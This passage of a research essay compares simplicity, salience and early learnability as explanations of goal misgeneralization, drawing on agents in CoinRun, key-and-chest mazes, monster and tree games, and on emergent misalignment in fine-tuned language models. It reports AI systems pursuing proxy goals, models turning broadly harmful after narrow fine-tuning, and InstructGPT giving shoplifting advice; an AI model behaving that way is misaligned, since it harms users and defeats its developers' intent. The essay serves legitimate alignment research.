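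Differences in training may be responsible. Langosco and colleagues used a learning rate and a bonus for random actions that were each ten times larger than in the corner game, and both could help an agent abandon a proxy sooner. Comparisons between the two studies are therefore unreliable, and the corner and the dish are the only pair of proxies within a single study where one is clearly simpler than the other.

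A stronger test would first measure the LLCs of the corner, dish and cheese policies in the walled mazes, then use them to predict how the thresholds will change with the number of dish grids and the length of training. Reaching the corner should end the episode, as reaching the dish does, so that both mistakes are penalized equally.

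## Can salience and early learning be told apart from simplicity?

Simplicity and salience gave opposite rankings for the corner and the dish in the walled mazes, but such cases are rare. A large patch of colour is usually easy to see, easy to use in a short rule and quick to learn, so all three accounts predict that a network will rely on it. The three accounts may describe the same preference, in which case there would be little point in asking which one explains the coin and maze agents.

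### The case for a single explanation

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained image classifiers on drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation each determined the label perfectly. For example, every image with the first label might show a small red square. They then showed the networks new combinations, such as a small blue triangle, and inferred which cue each network used from the labels it gave.

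All three kinds of network tested relied on colour more than on any other feature: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. ResNet20 also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. Ten runs with different initial weights gave nearly the same results. When colour no longer identified the label, size took its place.

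Scimeca and colleagues also estimated how much of the space of weights leads to each cue. They trained networks to use a particular cue, moved the weights randomly and trained again. Networks that used colour returned to it even after a large move, while networks trained on other cues switched to colour more often as the moves got larger. They also connected a colour-using network to an orientation-using one by a path of weight settings that all fitted the training images, and networks along most of that path used colour.

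To estimate complexity, they looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could label the training images by one cue with less than 1% error. It needed about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. ResNet20 had preferred the cues in this same order. They explain this with the parameter-volume argument from Valle Pérez and colleagues. The match isn't perfect, because shape came ahead of size in the test with displaced weights. That test also involves retraining, so it partly measures where gradient descent tends to go.

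Early learning seems to fit the same pattern. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks during training with a linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of its inputs. They measured how much of a network's success the linear classifier could account for:

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

Here Y is the correct label, F is the network's answer and L is the linear classifier's answer. I(F; Y) is how many bits of information F gives about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is how many it still gives once L is known. Early in training, μ was close to I(F; Y), so the linear classifier accounted for almost all of the network's success. On one task with CIFAR-10 photographs, it accounted for 80% at the end of this phase, compared with 31% for a random classifier that performed equally well. The network later learned more complicated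 distinctions, but μ stayed about the same even when the network fitted every training image.

These results suggest that a visible cue makes a short rule possible, the network learns that rule first, and what it learns first stays. However, Nakkiran and colleagues measured whether correct answers survived. Their networks kept what the linear classifier got right and later corrected its mistakes. An agent that first learned to run right and later learned to look for coins would show the same pattern, so the result supports the claim that networks learn simple rules first much more strongly than the claim that a wrong goal persists.

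### When "simple" means "easy to learn"

The case for merging the accounts depends heavily on how researchers measure simplicity. Scimeca and colleagues count a cue as complex if gradient descent needs a large network to learn it, and they measured this with one of the networks whose choices they wanted to explain. Under Marty and colleagues' measure, simple cues are learned early by definition.

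Both studies measured each cue separately and then predicted what networks would do when several cues were available. These predictions could have failed. Neither study goes as far as calling a cue simple because networks prefer it, which would let simplicity explain every result, including opposite ones. Marty and colleagues varied how reliable the cues were and how many watermark patterns a network had to learn. The number of training examples at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976 with the predicted number. This is good evidence that something measurable in advance governs the choice, but it can't show whether networks favor cues with short descriptions or cues they learn quickly.

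Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the initial weights. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposes a measure called leap complexity, which comes from the study of gradient descent but depends only on the function to be learned. Roughly, it is the largest number of new inputs that a network has to discover at once. Compare two functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1, hidden among many irrelevant inputs:

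- x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because no one or two of the inputs carry any information about the answer.
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because x₁ is informative alone and helps the network to find x₂, which helps it to find x₃.

The paper conjectures that training time grows as a power of the number of inputs, with an exponent that increases with the leap, and proves this for a restricted class of functions and networks. The second function takes longer to write down but should be much quicker to learn, so description length and early learnability are different properties, even if they often go together.

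A measure that doesn't involve training can also show when networks do not prefer simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways, including how well a list of outputs compresses. The three measures agreed closely. Networks with ReLU units produced simple functions at any depth and weight size. With tanh or sine units, greater depth and larger weights made the functions much more complex. This result depends on defining simplicity independently of what networks prefer.

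The same architectural choices changed which cue trained networks used. Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band beside each handwritten digit, and both predicted the label. They scaled up the input to every tanh, Gaussian or sine unit, which made the untrained networks' functions more complex. Networks with a small scale relied on colour, and networks with an intermediate scale were best at using the digit. The pictures stayed the same, which makes this better evidence for simplicity than a comparison between cues. But scaling up the input may also have made digits easier for the network to extract, and salience depends on the network as well as the picture.

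### A model with two weights

A tiny model shows exactly where the accounts separate. It receives two cues, z₁ and z₂, each +1 or −1, and computes

score = w₁ × 4z₁ + w₂ × z₂

The model's answer is the sign of its score. In training, both cues, z₁ and z₂, always match the label. z₁ is four times as strong, as if it were brighter, but the rules "follow z₁" and "follow z₂" are equally long. When the cues conflict, the model follows the one that contributes more to the score.

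| Way of choosing between the rules | Chance of following the stronger cue |
|---|---|
| By rule length alone | 50% |
| By drawing random weights and keeping those that fit | 84% |
| By gradient descent, starting with both weights at zero | 100% |

The 84% is (2/π) × arctan 4, if both weights are drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₁ becomes four times as large as w₂ and the stronger cue contributes 16 times as much. Under gradient descent, even a slightly stronger cue would always contribute more.

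Parameter volume includes some of what salience describes, but rule length includes none of it, so whether salience is a kind of simplicity depends on which measure a theorist adopts. Volume underestimates the advantage that gradient descent gives the stronger cue.

Early learning can then reverse the result temporarily. Suppose the model first trains on examples that contain only the weaker cue, until its score for the correct answer reaches 5, and then trains on examples that contain both cues. With the loss function given earlier for classifiers, the weaker cue stays dominant for about 16 times as long as the first stage took, and then the stronger cue overtakes it. The rule lengths and volumes are unchanged, so the weaker cue's temporary dominance is due entirely to the order of training.

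### Where the predictions diverge

The table applies the same reasoning to agents. Simplicity here means rule length, because parameter volume would blur the comparison with salience.

| Change to training | Simplicity | Salience | Early learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | Each goal's share of runs depends on the gap in bits | The most visible cue wins almost every run, unless two are about equally visible | Runs can differ by luck, and what an agent learns first predicts its final goal |
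| A larger or brighter cue, with the same rule | No effect | More agents follow the cue | More agents follow it only if they learn it sooner |
| The same levels in another order | No effect | No effect | Goals that the early levels favour become more common |
| Much longer training on the same levels | Agents move towards the simplest goal that fits | Agents go on following the most visible cue | Agents keep the first goal that worked |

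Repeating training with new seeds is the least informative of these tests unless experimenters also record what each agent learns first. Scimeca and colleagues' networks almost always relied on colour, while the goals of agents trained to reach a coloured line varied with the seed. Simplicity could explain both results if the options differed by many bits in the first case and by very few in the second. Salience could also explain both if the options differed greatly in visibility in the first case and only slightly in the second.

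The effect of cue size is clearer. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, added a texture to each CIFAR-10 photograph and fitted simple classifiers to the outputs of networks with fixed weights. When the texture always matched the label in training, the classifiers labelled 60% of images with conflicting textures and objects by texture at a strength of 0.15, and 90% at 0.50, although the rule "name the texture" was no shorter at the higher strength. A stronger texture may also hide more of the object, but the earlier experiments with circles and squares showed a similar effect without that problem.

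Experimenters can also measure salience from the images alone. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* attributes about 25% of the variation in a set of raw coloured-digit images to colour, and reports that networks readily pick up the features with the most variation. Enlarging a cue increases its share of the variation without changing the length of the rule that uses it.

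The most direct test of the effect of training order is in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, by Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They trained 207 small networks to sort eight items, each with three two-valued features. One feature was enough to classify six of the items, and the other two items were exceptions. Every network saw each item equally often over 240 trials, but the exceptions came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout, depending on the network.

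| When the exceptions appeared | Networks that ended with the simple rule alone | Networks that learned the exceptions too |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly late | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| Evenly throughout | 39.7% | 41.3% |
| Mostly early | 58.3% | 29.2% |

Rule length can't explain these differences, since all the networks were given the same items and rules. But the effect is the opposite of what persistence predicts. Networks that saw the exceptions early tended to end with the simple rule, as did people given the same sequences. If this carries over to CoinRun, placing the coin elsewhere in a few levels should work better near the end of training than at the start. However, the training was very short, and Rubruck and colleagues added noise to the networks at a level chosen to match human learning, so longer training might remove the effect.

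Other studies find that learning order and complexity both matter. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), both affected how strongly a network represented a feature, even after it had learned all the features. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that teaching a network the harder feature first narrows the gap in how strongly it represents the easy and hard features, but that learning order does not fully explain this gap. Brown and Young also found an effect of order in their maze agents, though mainly when the two targets shared a feature.

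Longer training has tended to reduce early differences. Park and colleagues trained whole networks on photographs where texture predicted the label with varying reliability, then fine-tuned them on images where texture predicted it very well.

| Early match between texture and label | Texture choices before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 7% | 83% | 100% |
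| 75% | 75% | 99% | 100% |

An epoch is one pass through the data, and the percentages are shares of conflicting images. This is only weak evidence against persistence, because the networks in the top row had hardly learned to recognise the objects. They classified only 31% of conflicting images correctly before fine-tuning, so they could still reduce their error a lot by learning to use texture. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, which are easier to recognise, a small convolutional network whose early textures matched 25% of the time still classified 63% of conflicting images by the digit after one epoch. A cue may need to work well before it can stop a network from switching to another.

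Two further results suggest that networks drift towards simple solutions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, but an architecture biased towards simplicity did not stay at a complex solution. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) joined each handwritten digit to a photograph, so that either image was enough to identify the label. An ordinary ReLU network ignored the photograph. A network with a learned activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) used the photograph more, but with enough training it came to rely mainly on the digit.

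All of these networks except the maze agents were classifiers. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. An agent's behaviour affects its training data, which gives it a source of path dependence that classifiers lack. Early learning could therefore matter more for agents than these experiments suggest.

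### A maze that crosses rule length with visibility

An experiment on agents could vary rule length and visibility independently. The 5 by 5 maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek built would suit it, because agents train there quickly. Each maze would contain two objects, one with a cross on it and one with a ring. Touching either would end the episode, but only the cross would earn a reward. Each object would also have two small square marks, left and right, coloured red or green. These marks would provide the proxy:

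- **Short rule:** the rewarded object's left mark is red and the other object's left mark is green. The right marks are random.
- **Long rule:** the rewarded object's two marks are the same colour, and the other object's marks are different colours.

All four combinations of marks are equally common under both rules, so the pictures contain the same colours in the same amounts, and only the relation between the marks and the reward differs. Stating the long rule requires mentioning both marks and comparing them, which makes it longer in almost any language. Combining each rule with each mark width (2 or 4 pixels) gives four groups. Training 100 agents in each group would take roughly 270 GPU-hours at the original speed.

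In the test, the object with the cross would have the unrewarded object's marks, and the object with the ring would have the rewarded object's marks. The experimenter would count how many agents in each group follow the marks.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| More agents follow the marks under the short rule, and size has no effect | Simplicity, measured by rule length |
| More agents follow large marks, and the rule has no effect | Salience |
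| Both changes matter | Separate effects, or a single effect of parameter volume |
| Neither change matters, but the cue an agent learns first predicts its choice | Early learnability |

A pilot study should first find a mark size at which some agents follow the marks and others follow the cross, because we would learn nothing from the experiment if nearly every agent followed the cross in all four groups. Even with a suitable mark size, comparing the sizes of the two effects wouldn't show which matters more in general, because doubling a mark's width and adding a comparison to a rule can't be measured on a common scale.

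The long rule would also be harder to learn early, because neither mark predicts the reward by itself, so an apparent effect of rule length could be an effect of learning speed. To check, the experimenter could train two more sets of agents on the same levels, including a few with only the marks and a few with only the cross and ring. One set would get the marks-only levels at the start and the cross-and-ring levels at the end, and the other would get the reverse order. Simplicity and salience predict no difference between the sets. More agents should follow the marks when the marks-only levels come first if first goals persist, or when those levels come last if the result from Rubruck and colleagues also holds here.

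The design could also test whether the accounts can be merged into one based on parameter volume. Before the choice test, the experimenter could train some agents to use only the marks and others to use only the cross, then estimate the local learning coefficient for each kind of agent. A single account would be enough if the difference between these coefficients predicted the share of mark-followers in all four groups and the order of levels made no difference.

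## How the explanations fare on other documented proxies

Nobody has yet run a maze experiment that varies rule length and visibility separately, but agents have also learned proxies in games unlike CoinRun and the corner maze. These cases are a fairer test of the simplicity account, because jbkjr and Langosco proposed it after seeing the CoinRun and maze results. However, the 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* used two of the cases below, the monsters and the trees, to argue that agents adopt simple goals, so those two aren't new evidence for its version of the account.

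### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by walking onto it, and reaching a chest with a key opened the chest and used up the key. Only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In a maze with 4 keys and 8 chests, each key can open a chest, so the agent should collect them all. With 8 keys and 4 chests, it needs only half the keys, but the trained agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues don't report how many unneeded keys it collected. Its reward was much lower in the test than in training, but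 that comparison also depends on how many chests each kind of maze contained.

The person who proposed the game in 2019 predicted this behaviour before anyone had trained an agent on it. If chests are everywhere, they reasoned, an agent will run into them on its way to the next key, so it can do well with the simple aim of collecting keys. One reader expected the proxy to appear mainly in agents that could see only the nearby squares, but the agents trained by Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw the whole maze and still learned to collect keys.

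The simplicity account predicts the result, because "collect keys and open chests" is shorter than a rule that also compares the number of keys in hand with the number of chests left. But Langosco and colleagues suggest an explanation closer to early learnability, which is that the agent gets to collect keys more often than it gets to open chests.

It isn't obvious why this should matter, because a key earns nothing by itself. The likely link is the critic. Over a single step, the advantage is roughly

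Â ≈ r + γV(after) − V(before)

where r is the reward, V is the critic's estimate of future reward, and γ is the discount, 0.999 in this experiment. Suppose the critic has learned that keys lead to opened chests, and its estimate rises from 3 to 3.8 when the agent picks one up. The advantage is then about 0.8 although r is zero, so training reinforces the pickup almost as if it had been rewarded.

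But learning can't start this way. The critic learns to assign value to keys only after the agent has opened some chests, and the first reward reinforces both collecting the key and opening the chest. Testing saved copies of the network from different stages of training could show whether the agent collects keys reliably before it opens chests reliably.

The agent's attempts to reach the keys in the corner of the screen give the salience explanation some support. They are what we would expect from an agent that heads for anything that looks like a key, since one with an accurate idea of what keys are for would ignore them. But visibility alone doesn't explain why the agent favoured keys over chests, which are also visible, and nobody has measured which of the two the network detects more easily.

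### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues trained agents in a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple. If it collides with a monster while it has a shield, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. Without a shield, it loses 1 point. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't simply outrun them. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

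Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, with ten seeds for each length. The best and worst seeds were dropped, and the remaining agents were tested on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but later in an episode the agents have often destroyed them all. At that point, the agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting many shields and ate fewer apples than the others. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

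The forum post lists several goals that would work about equally well in 25 steps:

| Candidate goal | What the agent would do once the monsters are gone |
|---|---|
| Collect shields and apples | Keep collecting shields |
| Collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples | Collect only apples |
| Collect exactly five shields, then apples | Collect only apples, once it has had five shields |

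The post concludes that the agent seems to have adopted the first goal, which is also the shortest. But according to Shah and colleagues, the agent collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them, though more than one that understood they had become useless. The account predicts that the agent would collect too many shields, but not this intermediate behaviour. One possible explanation is that shields lose value gradually as the number of monsters falls, so the agent learned part of the trend from its short episodes and didn't extend it far enough.

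It's also unclear whether simplicity explains the agent's goal here. The unconditional rule is shorter, but it also brings reward sooner, since a shield can save the agent a point within a few steps. The extra condition, "while monsters exist", makes no difference to reward until the monsters are gone, which hardly ever happens in 25 steps. Even an agent with no preference for short rules would therefore have little chance to learn the condition. Longer episodes don't separate the two explanations either, because they make the unconditional rule lose reward and also give the agent a chance to learn the condition.

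A test of training order like the one for CoinRun could distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter would keep the 25-step episodes but start a small share of them without monsters. Some agents would get those episodes at the beginning of training, and others would get them at the end.

Salience makes no clear prediction about shields and apples. The network receives object positions as grids of zeros and ones, so neither kind of object is brighter or larger. The absence of monsters may be harder to detect than an object, since the network has to check the whole grid. Giving the network an extra input that indicates whether any monsters remain would make their absence easier to detect without changing the rewards. If salience matters, agents trained on short episodes should then stop collecting shields sooner.

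### A habit that destroyed its own reward

In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down in a 10 by 10 grid. The grid holds at most ten trees. When there are fewer, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

where n is the number of trees standing. This comes to about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.22 with five and 0.09 with one. With no trees the formula gives zero, but the game sets a minimum of one in a million. Since an agent can't go on chopping faster than trees grow, it should leave most of them standing.

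The agent in this game learns continuously as it plays, and the grid never resets. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped down a tree. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and then collapsed, because it had cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid that it was playing at once. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to spare trees when only one to three were left. Eventually it mostly left trees alone until there were at least seven.

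A single policy was learning from all 256 copies, so they aren't independent, although the forum post treats them as evidence that the result is reproducible. Shah and colleagues provide better evidence when they state that runs with other seeds showed the same pattern.

The agent first learned a simple rule, to chop indiscriminately, and replaced it with a more complex one when the simple rule stopped earning reward. The trade-off version of the simplicity account predicts this, and the mouse in the open grid went through a similar sequence. But early learnability predicts the first stage just as well. A beginner that rarely chops never runs out of trees, so every improvement in its chopping earns more reward, and it has no experience from which to learn restraint. The agent eventually gave up indiscriminate chopping, which counts against the simplicity account's other claim, that the first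 behaviour persists.

The habit survived for a time because chopping in a bare grid brings no reward or penalty, which leaves the agent little to learn from. Neither account covers this cause. If all 256 grids were bare, a new tree would appear in one of them about once every 3,900 steps. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover. An agent's behaviour can therefore remove the experience needed to correct it, even when the correct rule is simple.

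Salience explains little about this game because the game contains only one kind of object. Nobody has measured the complexity of the successive policies. The forum post calls the early policy simpler because it responds in much the same way however many trees remain. That judgement is reasonable, but it was made after the behaviour was observed.

### Following the wrong partner

The agent that followed a misleading partner around a 3D world is a more useful case, because *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) documents its training well. The agent must visit coloured spheres in a repeating order that it isn't told. It gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 point for each wrong one. With five spheres, a guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. The expert partner was present for only part of the time in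 training, so the agent could earn more points by remembering the route as well as following.

Shah and colleagues found that, over 100 trials with the misleading partner, the agent scored far worse than one that moved at random, although it could observe its own penalties. An earlier version of Bhoopchand and colleagues' paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that the agent kept following a reliable partner even after the partner started making mistakes halfway through an episode. If the partner demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent repeated that route alone.

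Following the partner is probably the simplest policy that does well here. The alternative, trying an order and revising it after penalties, requires the agent to keep track of more. Even "follow the partner unless it leads to penalties" is longer than "follow the partner", and the exception was never needed in training because the expert was nearly always right. The simplicity account therefore predicts this case correctly.

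The results on salience are more informative because they come from an intervention. Bhoopchand and colleagues also trained the network to predict where its partner was. Without that task, the agent treated the partner as background noise. The task adds no reward for following and doesn't change the length of any rule, but it makes the partner's position easier for the network to use. So the cue had to be available before the agent could learn to follow it. However, agents trained without the task scored zero rather than learning a different goal, so the experiment doesn't show that agents learn to follow the more available of two cues when either would earn the reward.

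What happened to following over time is awkward for the idea that first goals persist. Bhoopchand and colleagues tracked the agent's dependence on its partner with this score:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the expert's score. The three A's are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the whole episode, for none of it, and for the first half. An agent that ignores its partner gets about 0, one that only follows gets about 0.75, and one that follows and then remembers the route gets about 1.

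In a small, empty world with four spheres, the score rose to 0.75, then to nearly 1, then fell back towards 0 as the agent learned to work out the order by experiment. The paper's *Description of Additional Supplementary Files* lists videos of the agent following at 15.9 billion training steps and acting independently at 26.7 billion. So the agent stopped relying on the first strategy that had earned it reward, without any misleading partners in training.

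The agent that Shah and colleagues tested was trained differently, on a curriculum that automatically made the worlds harder when the dependence score was high and easier when it was low. In a simpler experiment, where only the size of the world grew, the score stayed above 0.7 and the agent never became independent. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* attributes this to the steady supply of new tasks. Following lasted because the curriculum kept it useful, which is a better explanation than that the agent learned it first. Pairing the independent agent from the small world with a misleading partner would show whether it had also lost the proxy goal or had only learned to manage alone.

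### A question before every answer

The needless questions came from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Without training it further, Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer asks the user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluates the expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. They tested the model on expressions with zero, one, two and three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each.

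The model generally asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked something, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The prompt had indicated the intended behaviour by describing expressions with "zero or more" unknowns. The table gives the number of questions that each of three rules would produce.

| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two (as in the examples) | Three |
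|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about each unknown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask about each unknown, but ask at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The third rule describes the model's behaviour best, but it is the longest of the three, so the simplicity account makes the wrong prediction if simplicity is measured by length in ordinary English. A defender could redescribe the behaviour as "begin with a question, then continue sensibly" and argue that the second part adds no complexity because the model can already do arithmetic. That may well be right, but the defender would be choosing the description to fit the result.

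The behaviour is easier to explain by a salient pattern. In all ten examples, the computer's first reply is a question that begins with the same word, and language models are very good at continuing such patterns. Early learnability doesn't apply to the ten examples, because the model's weights didn't change and no behaviour was rewarded. Any habit the model already had came from its original training on text.

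### Bad advice in one field or in all

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples, can also have much wider effects than intended. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow rule (give bad advice about medicine) and a general one (give bad advice about everything). As in the monster game, the narrow rule is the general rule with a condition added.

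Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) compared the two solutions directly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. This is closer to a proper test of simplicity than any of the cases above, because it measures the competing solutions instead of judging them by how they sound. Which explanation it supports depends on the measure. If a stable solution is one that survives small changes to the weights, stability is closely related to a low local learning coefficient and thus to simplicity, whereas ease of reaching a solution is closer to early learnability.

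Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution in another way. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some runs would reach a different solution. None gave clearly better answers to general questions while fitting the financial examples equally well. This is consistent with the claim that the general solution is easier to find, but the search was limited because every run started from the same model and used the same examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same solution.

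There is also evidence that the general solution may not be general. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on four sets of bad examples, in twelve combinations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training examples in the model's internal activity. The fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The scores were averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, which generally makes correlations stronger than they would be for single prompts, but the pattern appeared in all twelve combinations.

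A model that had learned "give bad advice about everything" shouldn't improve with distance from its training data. The real behaviour lies between the two rules, much as the monster agent's did. It also depends on form. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) similarly found that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but largely because of a difference in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reason for the broad effect is still contested.

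### Starting from a trained network

Even a well-established explanation of emergent misalignment might not apply to the coin and cheese agents. Those agents started from random weights, so each policy's prior probability depended on how much of the whole weight space produced it. Emergent misalignment arises in fine-tuning, which starts from one point in that space. The relevant description length is then that of the change, K(f | pretrained model), which can be very different from K(f).

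A model trained on a large amount of text presumably already distinguishes good advice from bad, so making it prefer bad advice everywhere may take only a small adjustment. An agent built from scratch would need an enormous amount of machinery to give any advice at all. The same goal could therefore be the simplest one for a pretrained model and among the most complex for a new network.

Pretraining also affects the other two accounts. It determines which features are easy to extract, so salience depends on text the experimenter may never have seen. Pretraining makes it hard to say what the model learned first, too. That could be the helpfulness it learned before fine-tuning, in which case a small set of bad examples was enough to displace it, or an older tendency from the pretraining text, which fine-tuning may only have uncovered. Repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds wouldn't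 show which, because every run would start from the same pretrained model.

### Why published cases favour the proxy

All these cases are in the literature because the agent learned the proxy instead of the intended goal. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it happens. The same selection problem affects any attempt to judge the explanations by counting the cases they predict correctly.

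Suppose researchers build 20 games, and in 18 of them the proxy looks simpler than the intended goal, because they expect agents to adopt the proxy in such games. Suppose also that simplicity has no influence and agents adopt the proxy in half the games of each kind. If only the games where agents adopt the proxy are interesting enough to publish, there will be ten published cases, and the proxy will look simpler in nine of them. The simplicity explanation will then seem to be right 90% of the time, even though it is false.

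Shah and colleagues constructed an example by hand that shows how much the designer's choices can matter. An assistant learns to book flights by weighting cost, stops and night travel to match a traveller's past choices. The traveller likes cheap flights but twice paid more to avoid a stop, and the assistant ends up with weights that make it prefer expensive flights. If we draw each weight at random between −1 and 1 and keep the combinations that match both choices, about 81% of them favour expensive flights. The two training examples had therefore made the proxy the likely outcome before any learning took place, even though every rule has three weights and so none is longer than the others.

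Shah and colleagues suggest testing more systematically by listing features that stay fixed in training, varying each one in the test and recording how often the agent pursues the wrong goal. To compare the explanations, an experimenter would also have to rank the goals by each explanation beforehand and publish the games in which the agent pursued the intended goal. In the most useful games, the intended goal would be simpler than the proxy, but the proxy would be easier to see or would earn reward sooner. None of the published agent cases clearly fits that description.

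Cases that researchers find by accident avoid the designer's influence, though people still notice them only because something went wrong. One is the agent with the misleading partner. Shah and colleagues tentatively suggest another in InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, perhaps because its training had mostly rewarded informative answers to innocent questions. But the people who rated its answers in training had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If they preferred such answers, the model was doing what its training rewarded rather than pursuing a proxy.
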